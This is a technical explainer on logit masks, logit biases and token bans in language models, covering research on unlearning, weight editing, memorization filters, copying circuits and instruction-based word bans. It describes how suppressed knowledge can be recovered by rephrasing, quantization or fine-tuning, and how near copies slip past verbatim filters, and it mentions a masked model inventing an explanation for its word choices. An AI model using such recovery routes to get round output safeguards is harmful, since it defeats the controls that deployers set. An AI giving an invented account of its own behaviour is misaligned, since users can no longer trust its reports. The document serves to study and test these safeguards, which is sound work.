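To learn which tokens lead to short answers, the method sampled 64 answers to each training problem. Each time a token appeared at a sampled position, the method added to its score, and it added more when the answer was shorter. With the setting for Llama 3.1 8B, an answer half as long counted about 2.7 times as much. The method also divided each contribution by the probability the model gave the token, so that tokens didn't score highly just for being common. A token's bias is the logarithm of its score, after some smoothing and a shift that makes the biases average zero.

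On competition mathematics problems, the biases shortened Gemma 2 9B's answers by 5% and Llama 3.1 8B's by 8%. Cohen and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy close to normal. Qwen3 4B's answers did not change in length, but they averaged 1,018 tokens under a limit of 1,024, so a small effect would have been hard to see. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, cut the length of Llama's answers by half.

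In Llama's answers, the biases made 4,023 tokens less likely and 141 more likely. Words for checking typically became about a quarter less likely, and " Check" fell especially sharply. Cohen and colleagues warn that this can suppress useful verification too, but they didn't count how much checking remained. The biases also made the end-of-text token more likely, so some of the shortening may come from the model stopping earlier.

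### What to expect from a ban on one token

All these experiments changed the logits of many tokens. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest to banning a single word. It suppresses only "Wait" and "wait", and only where their probability is low, because reflections that merely confirm earlier work tend to begin there. This shortened the output and preserved accuracy. Other tokens could still start the checks the model needed.

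Masking one token will probably have only a small effect on a habit such as rechecking. Qian and colleagues observed that a model may write "But wait" when "Wait" is banned. Even if every version of the word is masked, a model can start a check with "But" or redo the calculation. The ban may still break up some chains of repeated doubt, since each "wait" makes the next one more likely.

None of these experiments measured tone, but the same reasoning suggests that banning one word would change it only slightly. If a model sounds too apologetic, masking " sorry" still leaves "I apologize" and "unfortunately". A ban works better when readers object to the word itself, such as an irritating "hmm".

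A **topic** depends even less on a single token. A model that can't write a client's name can still describe the client's products, location and legal troubles. The main exception is when the banned word is the whole answer. The ban can then lead the model to write about another subject, as it did in Latitude's test with " Paris".

Two results would challenge these expectations. The first would be a large drop in checking after a ban on "Wait" alone, compared with a ban on an equally common word. This test would need a generous length limit and a judge who looks for recalculation, whatever words introduce it. The second would be models correcting many more errors when "Wait" is inserted after a wrong step than when "Next" is. The word itself would then be helping to cause corrections, and banning it could prevent some of them.

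## What the model still knows under a mask

A mask leaves the model's knowledge intact, so a user who rephrases a question can often get the banned information in other words. Some methods change the model itself, but in recent tests most of them also left much of the knowledge in place.

### Why the mask leaves the model unchanged

The logits a model computes before any mask, called raw logits, depend only on its parameters and on the tokens in the text so far. Writing θ for the parameters and x₁ to xₜ for the tokens,

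z = f(θ, x₁, …, xₜ).

The sampler then uses z + M, where M is the mask. M is not an input to f, so it can affect later raw logits only by changing which tokens the sampler picks.

Two runs with the same prompt, one masked and one not, have the same hidden state and raw logits at the first generated position, because the prompt is the only text so far. Some hardware produces tiny rounding differences, but these also occur between two unmasked runs. The hidden states and raw logits continue to match as long as the sampler picks the same tokens in both runs. In the soup example, they diverge after the sampler picks " pot" in one run and " pan" in the other.

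Anyone with an open model can check this by saving the text and raw logits of a masked run, then feeding the finished text to the model without the mask. The raw logits should match at every position, including those after " pan".

The ban lasts only while the software applies the mask. If the next request omits it, the model answers as if the ban had never existed. If a user removes the mask partway through a text, the banned token competes at its full raw logit from the next step on. The ban then affects the output only through the text already written. For example, a recipe that has mentioned a pan twice will probably keep calling it a pan.

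### Reading the raw logits

In Hugging Face's library, `output_logits=True` returns the raw logits and `output_scores=True` returns the processed scores. Both outputs contain one list per generated token, with a number for every token in the vocabulary. Applying softmax to the whole raw list gives the probability the model assigned to the banned token before the mask removed it.

A banned token's high probability before masking doesn't always reflect knowledge. If the prompt mentions Paris three times, the model may give " Paris" a high logit only because it tends to repeat words from the prompt. A control prompt helps distinguish repetition from knowledge. If " Paris" has a high probability after "The capital of France is" and a low one after "The capital of Italy is", the model has linked the name to the country.

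A low removed probability is even harder to interpret. The model may begin with "The capital is" and reach " Paris" three tokens later. It may also spell the name another way, as GPT-3 did with " par". Once a masked run has written "France is a", the name no longer fits the sentence, so its logit there doesn't indicate whether the model knows the capital.

A model can also hold information about an answer that its output probabilities don't reveal. *Inside-Out* (2025) ranked candidate answers in two ways, using a model's outputs and using its internal state. The internal rankings were more accurate in all three models tested, with an average relative gap of 40%.

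### A test with "Paris" banned

A more direct way to look for the knowledge is to ask questions that the model can answer without the banned word. Suppose a string-level ban covers "Paris" in every segmentation. A current chat model should still manage answers like these:

| Request | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Describe the capital of France. | "It lies on the Seine and is home to the Louvre." |
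| What is the capital of France called in Italian? | "Parigi" |
| Name a landmark in the capital of France. | "The Eiffel Tower" |
| Which is the capital of France: A. Lyon, B. Paris, C. Nice, D. Lille? Answer with one letter. | "B" |

In the multiple-choice question, the letter is the first token the model generates, so the ban doesn't change its raw logit. The mask multiplies the probabilities of all four letters by the same factor, so if "B" was the most likely letter before the ban, it still is. Under greedy decoding, the ban can change the answer only if the model would otherwise have generated "Paris" instead of a letter. The question also shows that the model can still read the banned word, because the prompt contains it.

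Each question should also go to the model without the ban, since a model that picks Lyon either way didn't know the answer to begin with. Multiple-choice questions should be asked in four shuffled versions, because a model that guesses has a 1 in 4 chance of getting one right but only a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right. A description should be specific enough for someone else to identify the city from it. A translation should be into a language that has a different name for the city. The German name is also "Paris", so a failure to translate into German would only show that the ban works.

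The same approach works on a client's name. A user could ask for the client's initials, head office or main product, or have the model spell the name with hyphens between letters. When the banned word is the only acceptable answer, the model may give a false one, but that doesn't mean the true answer is no longer stored in the model.

### Removing knowledge and suppressing output

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people often treat as one. Removal takes the influence of particular training data out of the model. Output suppression makes unwanted content less likely to reach the user, by changing either the model or the software around it. A logit mask suppresses output by changing only the software, as an output filter does.

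The most thorough form of removal is to train a new model without the data, which is often too expensive. Even then, the model could produce a phone number that its developers had deleted from the training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Conversely, suppression doesn't count as removal. If a law required a company to remove specific training data, Bogen and colleagues think that methods without a guarantee of removal would probably not satisfy it.

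A filter needs information about whatever it blocks. For example, a firm that bans a client's name has to store that name, or token IDs that anyone with the tokenizer can turn back into it. The firm therefore has to protect its ban list.

The survey *SoK* (2025) describes suppression methods that act on the prompt, the hidden states or the logits. One method trains an assistant model to memorize the unwanted text, then subtracts a multiple of the assistant's logits from the main model's. The subtraction depends on the context, so in principle it could lower the logit of " Paris" in an answer about France but not in "plaster of Paris". Because it subtracts a finite amount, the token remains possible.

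Some developers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and freeze the original ones. *SoK* points out that this can't erase what the model has learned, because the original weights don't change.

### Deleting the token's output row

Masking a token has the same effect on the output as deleting its row from the unembedding table. In *The Vocabulary Tax*, Singkul (2026) studied how to shrink models by deleting the rows of tokens that a user doesn't need. To test the shrunken models, Singkul left the tables intact and ran softmax over only the remaining rows, as a mask does, which gives exactly the same probabilities as deletion.

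Deletion makes the ban harder to undo, because someone who receives the shrunken model can't switch the token back on with a setting. They could still copy the deleted row from the original model if that model is public. In a model with separate input and output tables, deletion leaves the layers and the token's embedding row unchanged, so the model would pass the Paris test as it does with a mask.

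Tied weights complicate deleting a token's row, because the model also uses that row to read the token. Lopardo and colleagues found that a shared table resembles a separate output table more than a separate input table (cosine similarities of 0.72 and 0.53 after the best linear mapping), but the model still needs it for reading. A developer can either copy the table and delete the row only from the output copy, which uses more memory, or delete the shared row and rebuild the tokenizer without the token.

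With a rebuilt tokenizer, " Paris" in a prompt would reach the model as smaller pieces, such as " Par" and "is". Models usually handle split words well, so this would do little to keep the model from understanding the name. The pieces would also become the name's canonical segmentation, so a sampler that allows only canonical segmentations would no longer stop the model from spelling the name with them.

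Removing a token can also stop the tokenizer from producing other tokens. If the original tokenizer builds " Parisian" by merging " Paris" and "ian", the rebuilt one, which lacks " Paris", could no longer produce " Parisian" when it encodes text, even though the row for " Parisian" is still in the table. Singkul prevents this by keeping every token that a longer one depends on, but here that would mean keeping the banned token.

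### Weight editing

Weight editing changes some of a model's parameters so that it gives a different answer to a factual question. Developers use it to correct outdated facts and to remove personal information. ROME and MEMIT are two well-known methods.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that these methods leave the original fact in place and redirect the model's attention so that the fact no longer comes up. The paper's mask switches off selected weights, not logits. After training on a small set of edits, it also restored the original answers for edited facts outside that set. The training couldn't have supplied those answers, so the edited model must still have contained them.

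*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovers facts from edited models without changing any weights. Its method learns a signal that, when added to the prompt, steers the model back to its earlier answer. The paper concludes that editing may suppress a fact without fully eliminating it.

### How much unlearning removes

Unlearning usually means further training that makes chosen texts or answers less likely. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the normal training objective on the material to forget. Developers typically add normal training on other material so that the model keeps its general abilities.

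*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning methods erase facts or only make them harder to reach. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that should have been removed, then asked about other such facts that nobody could guess from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned during pretraining.

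Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied six unlearning methods to three open models, then counted how many of the apparently forgotten answers they could recover without giving the models new information. In one test, they stored the models' weights at lower precision. Unlearning often changes weights so little that this rounding cancels the change. After gradient ascent, rounding brought back 78% to 86% of the lost answers to direct questions, depending on the model.

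Indirect questions also often uncovered knowledge in unlearned models. Such a model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is on. This resembles the Paris test, although the developers had changed these models' weights.

On Llama 3.1 8B, a method called PALU let at most 13% of the lost answers return in any recovery test, but it halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks. Another method, RMU, kept 99% of the reasoning score but removed the facts poorly. None of the six methods combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning.

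Newer unlearning methods are making some progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) extends an existing method and tests it by retraining models that had forgotten to a similar degree. The models unlearned with the extension regained less of the lost knowledge on both datasets.

### Repeated sampling

Many tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, so they miss answers the model would give only occasionally. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) sampled up to 128 answers per question and scored the most revealing one. The table shows results for questions about fictional authors, using Llama 3.2 1B at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. A score of 1 would mean the model revealed the correct answer to every question.

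| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Trained without these authors | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In the second row, a model that had never seen these authors still scored 0.62 with 128 tries, so much of what looks like leaked knowledge in the other rows must be lucky guessing. NPO leaks more than this baseline, and BLUR-NPO leaks slightly less.

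RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples the model's answers during training and adds the most revealing ones to the material to be forgotten. The resulting model answers correctly far less often than a model that knew nothing about the authors in that material would. RULE has therefore probably taught the model to avoid the correct answers, which is closer to very effective suppression than to ignorance.

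Like a finite logit bias, unlearning makes an answer less likely without ruling it out. With a top-p of 0.2, extra attempts revealed almost nothing more. A mask would keep the banned token ID out of even a million sampled answers, but the first answer could still give the information in different words.

### Memorized text and personal data

Models memorize some of their training data and can reproduce passages word for word. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a mask designed to prevent this. Before accepting each token, the software checks whether it would complete a ten-token sequence from a stored list of training text. If so, the software sets the token's probability to zero and the sampler picks another.

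The test used GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public, and a list of every ten-token sequence that occurred in that data at least ten times. The filter blocked all exact copies of these sequences and made the output much less similar to the original text overall. Some near copies still got through, because changing one token in every ten is enough to pass the filter. The models changed a spelling, adjusted the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorized passage.

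GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar weakness at the time. It had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Copilot correctly stopped when given the start of a famous function from the video game Quake. But when Ippolito and colleagues translated the variable names into French, it wrote out the rest of the function with French names.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much exact matching misses. They gave each model the start of a training passage and calculated the probability that it would continue the passage exactly or with a few tokens changed. From OLMo 2 32B, they could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. Some passages had no measurable chance of an exact copy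 but a probability above 0.85 of a near copy.

In one of their examples, Llama 1 13B had a 0.143 probability of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Two near copies had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067. If a filter rejected the exact copy and resampled until it got something else, the near copies would make up (0.148 + 0.067) / (1 − 0.143), or about 25%, of the accepted outputs, compared with 21% without the filter. Each near copy would become slightly more likely for the same reason that banning " pot" makes " pan" more likely.

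Personal data often has a fixed format, which makes it easier for a filter to detect. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a 2025 proposal, uses masks to stop models from writing e-mail addresses, US social security numbers, IP addresses and credit card numbers. The software searches a window of recent text for the beginning of one of these patterns and masks the tokens that would continue it, instead of deleting the data after a reader may have seen it.

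The proposal reports a substantial reduction in leaks on synthetic data and describes its privacy guarantees as provable. Those guarantees can cover only text that matches the patterns. A model could still write a card number in words, or an e-mail address as "jane at example dot com". Names and medical details have no fixed format, so a pattern can't catch them reliably. The mask also blocks private and public addresses alike, so a customer service assistant might be unable to give out the company's own e-mail address.

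A model can also produce personal information it never memorized. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a model someone's address and demographic details and asks about that person's health. The model may infer the answer from what it learned about similar people. Filtering out memorized text would not prevent this, nor would removing that person's records from the training data.

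## Prompts that contain the banned token

A logit mask applies only to tokens the model writes, so the model processes a banned token in the prompt as if there were no ban. Language models tend to repeat words from the prompt, so the mask removes more probability than usual when it keeps the token out of the output. If the task is to copy the banned word exactly, anything the model writes instead is an error.

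### How the model reads a banned token

Suppose the mask bans " pot" and a user asks, "Should I use a pot or a pan for soup?" The model processes " pot" like any other token, and the sampler isn't involved until the prompt ends, when it picks the first output token. The model can also compute logits at earlier positions, and vLLM returns the probabilities for those positions on request, but the sampler doesn't pick a token there because the next one is already in the prompt.

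The model can therefore compare the two and give a sensible answer, such as "The deeper one, because it holds more liquid." But if its answer begins with "Use a", the next token would probably be " pot", which the mask blocks. The most likely replacement is " pan", because the question has just mentioned it, and the model then recommends the opposite of what it would have said without the mask.

The mask isn't part of the model's input. Unless the prompt mentions the ban, the model's only evidence of it is odd words in its own output, so a user who asks why the model avoids "pot" may get an invented explanation.

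### Why the prompt makes the word more likely

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, have already appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. Many of these must be common words like "the", but names, technical terms and variable names recur too, so a model that learns to predict such text also learns to copy.

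The best-known copying mechanism is the induction circuit. It consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains the circuit using the sequence "a b c a b":

1. A head in an early layer looks from each token to the one before it. The position of "c" then also carries the information that "b" came before.
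2. At the second "b", a head in a later layer searches for a position that carries this information, and finds "c".
3. The later head copies "c" to the output, so the model predicts "c" as the next token.

The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can look for it with random tokens. They give the model a random sequence twice in a row and measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a head that attends at random. Copying also depends on the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each position separately. Switching off that block affected copying at least about as much as switching off the strongest induction head.

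*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has already mentioned Michael Jordan. When "Michael" appears again, the circuit strongly raises the logit of "Jordan", so the model doesn't continue with "Jackson" or "Faraday". The evidence that large models rely on this circuit comes mainly from their behaviour.

Copying raises a token's odds in the same way as a positive logit bias. Suppose " pot" normally has a 1% probability at some step, and its presence in the prompt raises its logit by 8. The table shows what happens with and without a ban.

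| | " pot" not in the prompt | " pot" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with no ban | 1% | 97% |
| Probability with a bias of −5 | 0.007% | 17% |
| Probability with a mask | 0 | 0 |
| Factor by which the mask raises other tokens | 1.01 | 31 |

A moderate bias can therefore look reliable in tests and fail when a user mentions the word. OpenAI warns on its help page that the effect of a bias depends on the prompt. The mask blocks " pot" whether or not the prompt contains it, but when the prompt does, every other token becomes 31 times as likely as it would be without the mask, including misspellings and poor substitutes.

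A newer model design could create a gap even in a mask. Godey and Artzi add a second output to the model, which predicts the next token by pointing to a position in the earlier text. The final probability of a token v is

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_LM(v) + λ · p_copy(v),

where p_LM comes from the ordinary logits, p_copy comes from the pointer, and λ is the weight the model gives to copying at that step. If the software masks only the ordinary logits, p_LM is zero but the second term remains. With λ at 0.5 and a copy probability of 0.9, the banned token would still have a probability of 45%. The software would have to apply the ban after combining the two. So far, Godey and Artzi have trained such models only up to 1.7 billion parameters, and the models discussed elsewhere in this context have a single output.

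### Tasks that need exact copying

When a task requires the banned word itself, every substitute is wrong. Suppose a clinic doesn't want its assistant to discuss prices, so a developer masks every single-token form of "price". A receptionist then asks the assistant to write to Dr. Price, and the prompt also mentions a colleague, Dr. Patel. After "Dear Dr.", the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

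| Next token | Without the mask | With the mask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Price" | 97% | 0% | "Dr. Price" |
| " Pr" | 1.2% | 40% | "Dr. Price", spelled " Pr" + "ice" |
| " Patel" | 0.9% | 30% | a letter to the wrong doctor |
| " Pry" | 0.6% | 20% | "Dr. Pryce" |
| all others | 0.3% | 10% | another name, or none |

In the second row the ban fails, but the letter is correct. A string-level ban would succeed by masking "ice" after " Pr", but the model might then write the wrong name, "Dr. Pritchard". A more thorough ban therefore causes more errors in copying tasks.

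The model also tends to repeat the first error. Once the letter contains "Dr. Pryce", the model has two spellings of the name to copy and the mask blocks one of them, so the model will probably write "Pryce" in the rest of the letter. A consistent misspelling looks deliberate, so a proofreader may miss it, and the software reports no error.

Near misses can also match the style of the prompt. When Latitude banned " Paris", GPT-3 answered " paris". The prompt had spelled "france" in lower case when asking for its capital, which probably made the lower-case answer more likely.

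Other tasks fail in similar ways:

- **Repetition.** Asked to repeat "Put the pot on the stove", the model may write "Put the pan on the stove". It may then notice the mismatch, apologize and make the same mistake again.
- **Quotation.** Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. A ban on em dashes, which many users set for reasons of style, changes the punctuation of any quoted sentence that contains one. A ban on a word can turn an accurate quotation into a false one.
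- **Code.** If a program has a variable called `pot` and the model writes `pan`, the program usually stops with an error. If it also has a variable called `pan`, it may run and produce a wrong result.
- **Data keys.** A program that looks for the field "price" in the model's output won't find it if the model has written "cost". It may then treat the price as missing.
- **Tool arguments.** An agent that has to copy a file name or e-mail address may open the wrong file or write to the wrong person.

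Wrong code or a wrong data key often causes an error that someone can trace. A wrong name, quotation or address is more dangerous because the output looks normal.

In *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer got the title "Whispers of the Engine Guru" from GPT-4o mini. With a logit bias against "Engine" and " Engine", the title became "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard". The bias didn't cover "Guru", but that word changed too, because the model generated it after " Wrench". The new title is just as good as the old one, but it would have been wrong if Engine Guru had been the name of a company.

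The developer asked whether the API could report when a bias had changed the output. The simplest check is to run the same request without the bias, as the developer did. Another developer has reported that the service calculates the returned probabilities without the bias. If so, output generated at temperature 0 can be checked without a second request, because the bias has probably changed the choice wherever the chosen token isn't the most probable one in the returned list.

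### When the prompt itself forbids the word

An instruction ban normally names the forbidden word, which puts that word in the prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how often such instructions fail with the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B. The study used 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", each with one expected one-word answer. Equal numbers of prompts covered idioms, facts, common sense, creative descriptions, and surreal or counterfactual scenes. Another language model, which had not seen the expected answers, checked that each one was the best answer.

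Rana ran every prompt with and without the sentence "Do not use the word 'X' anywhere in your answer", where X was the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt with the instruction, for a total of 40,000, and did not use a logit mask. Rana also measured the probability of the expected word without the instruction, counting its variants with capitals and leading spaces, and called this probability the semantic pressure.

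| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

A curve fitted to all the answers rises from 5% at zero pressure to 45% when the word would otherwise be certain. Its formula is

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀)),

where P₀ is the semantic pressure. It predicts the average for a group of prompts well, but individual prompts vary widely around it. Someone who wants to know whether an instruction will be enough can therefore get a rough idea from the word's probability without the instruction, but still has to test the actual prompt.

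#### Does naming the word make it more likely?

An instruction not to use a word sometimes makes the word more likely. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's answer under greedy decoding contained the forbidden word, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures and in 13% of the successes. In total, the probability rose for about 410 prompts, or one in six.

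The effect was most striking where the model would rarely have written the word if the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Of the 1,004 prompts with a semantic pressure below 20%, 62 failed, and in those 62 the instruction raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points.

Most failures happened instead because the instruction didn't lower the word's probability enough. The drop was more than 10 points in 40% of all failures and 10 points or less in the remaining 33%. At a semantic pressure of 80% or more, the average drop was 90 points in successes and 19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because a word can't be the model's top answer if its probability has fallen to almost zero.

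The claim in the paper's title, that negative constraints "backfire", holds in a minority of cases. Telling a model not to use a word usually helps, but it is unreliable when that word is the obvious answer.

#### What happens in the last layers

Rana also looked for the point inside the model where successes and failures separate. A technique called the logit lens computes logits after every layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

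Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The forbidden word's probability was close to zero in every condition up to layer 21. It rose only in layers 22 to 27. The table gives the average probability of the word's first token after the last layer, for prompts with a semantic pressure of 80% or more.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that succeeded | 93% | 22% |
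| Prompts that failed | 94% | 86% |

Without the instruction, the two groups are almost identical, so the failures weren't simply the prompts with the strongest pull towards the word.

Rana then split the word's logit into contributions from each part of the model. In the last layer, the feed-forward block added 12.4 to the logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. The attention heads subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Both differences made the logit higher in failures, and the feed-forward block accounted for most of the gap.

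To test whether these layers cause the difference, Rana replaced the hidden state at the last position in 250 prompts with the one from the run without the instruction, one layer at a time. Replacing it after any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect. In successes, replacing it after the last layer raised the word's probability by 38 percentage points, because this removed the effect of the instruction. In failures, replacing it after layer 24 lowered the probability by 15 percentage points, because the instruction had made the model more likely to write the word.

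The test did not support the popular explanation that the model writes the forbidden word because it attends more to that word than to "Do not". The model attended more to the forbidden word in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison with successes and contained several other errors. Rana corrected them and reran all the experiments for the second version, which is the source of the figures given here.

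The study covers one 7-billion-parameter model and one-word answers. Such short answers are a hard case for an instruction ban because the best answer is forbidden and the model has no room to rephrase.

### Adding a mask to the instruction

Rana tested only instructions. A mask would reduce the probability of each masked token to zero, even in the prompts where the instruction failed. To block every answer that Rana counted as a violation, it would have to cover several tokens, because the count includes the word in any capitalization. The target's preferred spelling was a single token in only 1,071 of the 2,500 prompts, so most targets would need a string-level ban.

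The instruction can also reduce how much probability the mask has to remove. At the average probabilities in the last table, a mask without an instruction would multiply the probabilities of the other tokens by about 14 to 17. With an instruction that succeeded, the factor would be only 1.3, because the instruction has already shifted probability to other answers. With one that failed, it would be about 7. But in prompts where the instruction raised the word's probability, the mask would have to remove more than if the prompt had never mentioned the word.

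A mask also lets a user leave the word out of the instruction, for example by masking " Paris" and writing "Do not name any cities" in the prompt. Rana suggests wordings like this but did not test them. A firm with a secret client could use the same approach to keep the client's name out of a prompt that a user might persuade the model to reveal.

*Don't Say It!* compared instructions and masks on 194 Italian cards from the game Taboo. The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules, which forbid the words listed on each card and others with the same root.

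| Model | Instruction | Mask | Stepping back after a forbidden word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With no ban, Gemma followed the rules on 34.0% of the cards and gpt-oss-20b without reasoning followed them on 24.7%, so both methods helped a lot. These descriptions could be up to 30 words long, which may be one reason Gemma obeyed the instruction more often than Rana's model did on its hardest prompts.

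Almost all the failures under the mask occurred when a model's description included the target, the word the other player has to guess. The prompt contains the target, but neither the instruction nor the mask forbids it. One likely reason for these failures is that the mask blocks the words most closely related to the target, and some of their probability then shifts to the target itself, which the model can copy from the prompt. When banning one sensitive word, it therefore helps to check the prompt for others.

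The mask did not make the descriptions less useful. Human players guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written under the mask or the stepping-back method, and from 23% of those written under an instruction. The test involved eight people and 80 cards, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper suggests that instructions make models too cautious, while a mask leads them to use less obvious but more precise wording.

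To find out whether an instruction improves a particular mask, a user can run the same prompts with no ban, with each method alone and with both. For each run, the user can measure the banned token's raw probability at each step, how often the word appears in any spelling, how often copied names and quotations match the prompt, and how often the model completes the task. If the raw probability rises when the prompt names the word, the instruction is giving the mask more probability to remove.

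### Settings that depend on the prompt

A mask on a single token does not depend on the prompt, but several related settings do. The table covers models that process the prompt and answer as one continuous text, as most current language models do.

| Setting | Counts prompt tokens? |
|---|---|
| Mask or logit bias on a single token | no |
| Repetition penalty (Hugging Face, vLLM) | yes |
| Presence and frequency penalties (vLLM) | no |
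| Block on repeated sequences (Hugging Face) | yes |
| `min_length` (Hugging Face) | yes |
| `min_new_tokens` (Hugging Face) | no |
| Ban on a word of several tokens (Hugging Face) | yes |
| Ban on a word of several tokens (vLLM) | no |

A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The usual formula divides a positive logit by the penalty and multiplies a negative one by it. In the soup example, if the prompt contained " pot", a penalty of 1.2 would lower that token's logit from 8 to about 6.7 and its probability from 84% to 59%. Hugging Face gives the example prompt "I'm not going to". With a penalty of 1.1, a small model's second sentence begins "I'll just have to", but when the penalty ignores the prompt, it begins "I'm going to have to".

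An instruction that bans a word can therefore trigger the penalty by naming the word, but only for the token ID that appears in the prompt. If the instruction puts the word in quotation marks, as Rana's did, the tokenizer will usually choose the version without a leading space. The penalty then doesn't affect the version with a leading space, which the model would write in the middle of a sentence.

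A repetition penalty could have affected the results of *Don't Say It!*, which used a penalty of 1.2 for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning but none for the other models. If the penalty applied to words in the prompt, as it does by default in Hugging Face's library, it made the forbidden words listed there less likely in the output. Some of reasoning's 25-point advantage under the instruction may therefore come from the penalty.

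**Blocks on repeated sequences** are stricter, because they set the logit of any token that would complete a repeat to minus infinity. Hugging Face's `no_repeat_ngram_size` stops the model from writing any sequence of a given length that is already in the text. Hugging Face warns that with a length of two, an article about New York might name the city only once. If the prompt already contains the name as the same two tokens, the model can't write it that way at all. This setting can also stop the model from quoting text exactly, even when no particular word is banned.

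A related setting, `encoder_no_repeat_ngram_size`, blocks only sequences that appear in the prompt. In Hugging Face's example, Alice says she loves cats and asks Bob what he loves. The model has Bob repeat "I love cats" without the setting, but answer "My cats are very cute" when it is on.

In Hugging Face, setting `encoder_repetition_penalty` above 1 makes tokens from the prompt more likely, which helps a summary stay close to its source. In one example, it changes "The third member's name was not mentioned" to "The third member's name was Bob", because Bob is in the prompt. This setting can't undo a mask, but it could cancel out a small negative bias.

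Hugging Face's `min_length` setting masks the end-of-text token until the text reaches a minimum length, but that length includes the prompt. With a prompt of 200 tokens and a minimum of 100, the mask never applies. To set a minimum length for the answer alone, a user needs `min_new_tokens`.

A banned word made of several tokens can still appear if the prompt ends with its first tokens and the output begins with the rest, because vLLM looks for the first tokens only in generated text. Hugging Face's software receives the prompt and the output as one list, so it should catch this case. In vLLM, a developer can catch it with a custom processor, which can receive the token IDs of the prompt and the output as separate lists. The processor could also lift the ban when the prompt contains the word and the task is to copy it.

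**Earlier chat turns** become part of the prompt, because a chat application usually sends the conversation so far with each new message. If the model wrote a client's name before the ban began, the name stays in the conversation and the model will tend to copy it. The developer can reduce this tendency by replacing the name in the stored messages. A presence penalty in vLLM, by contrast, counts only tokens in the current answer.

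A developer can write the start of an answer and have the model continue it. The mask doesn't apply to this **prefilled text**, so a banned token in it will reach the reader if the application displays the whole answer.

If the prefilled text ends with a space, GPT-3's natural next token is "Paris" (ID 40313 in Latitude's post), which a ban on " Paris" (ID 6342) alone would not block. Developers can reduce this risk by removing the final space.

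## Testing a ban and choosing between a mask and other remedies

A mask can work perfectly while the word still appears in another spelling, or while the answers get worse, so one test isn't enough. A user can run these checks in order, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Assert that the banned ID never occurs among the IDs the model generates.
2. Search the decoded text for the banned string and its variants.
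3. Log the removed probability at each step.
4. Compare task scores with and without the ban.
5. Have people or another model count paraphrases of the banned idea.

The test should also run the same prompts on the model without the ban. If the word rarely appears there, its absence under the ban is weak evidence that the ban works.

### Checking the generated IDs

The ID check takes one line of code, but it has to use only the IDs the sampler returned, not the prompt's IDs. Re-encoding the finished text can give a false alarm, because the tokenizer would merge the separately sampled tokens " p" and "ot" into the banned token " pot".

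A single occurrence of the banned ID proves that something is wrong with the software or its settings. If the ID never appears and its processed score is minus infinity at every step, the mask is working. The guarantee then covers all later outputs, regardless of how many were tested, as long as the software keeps applying the mask. An upgrade could break the mask, so the assertion should stay in the finished application and run on every output.

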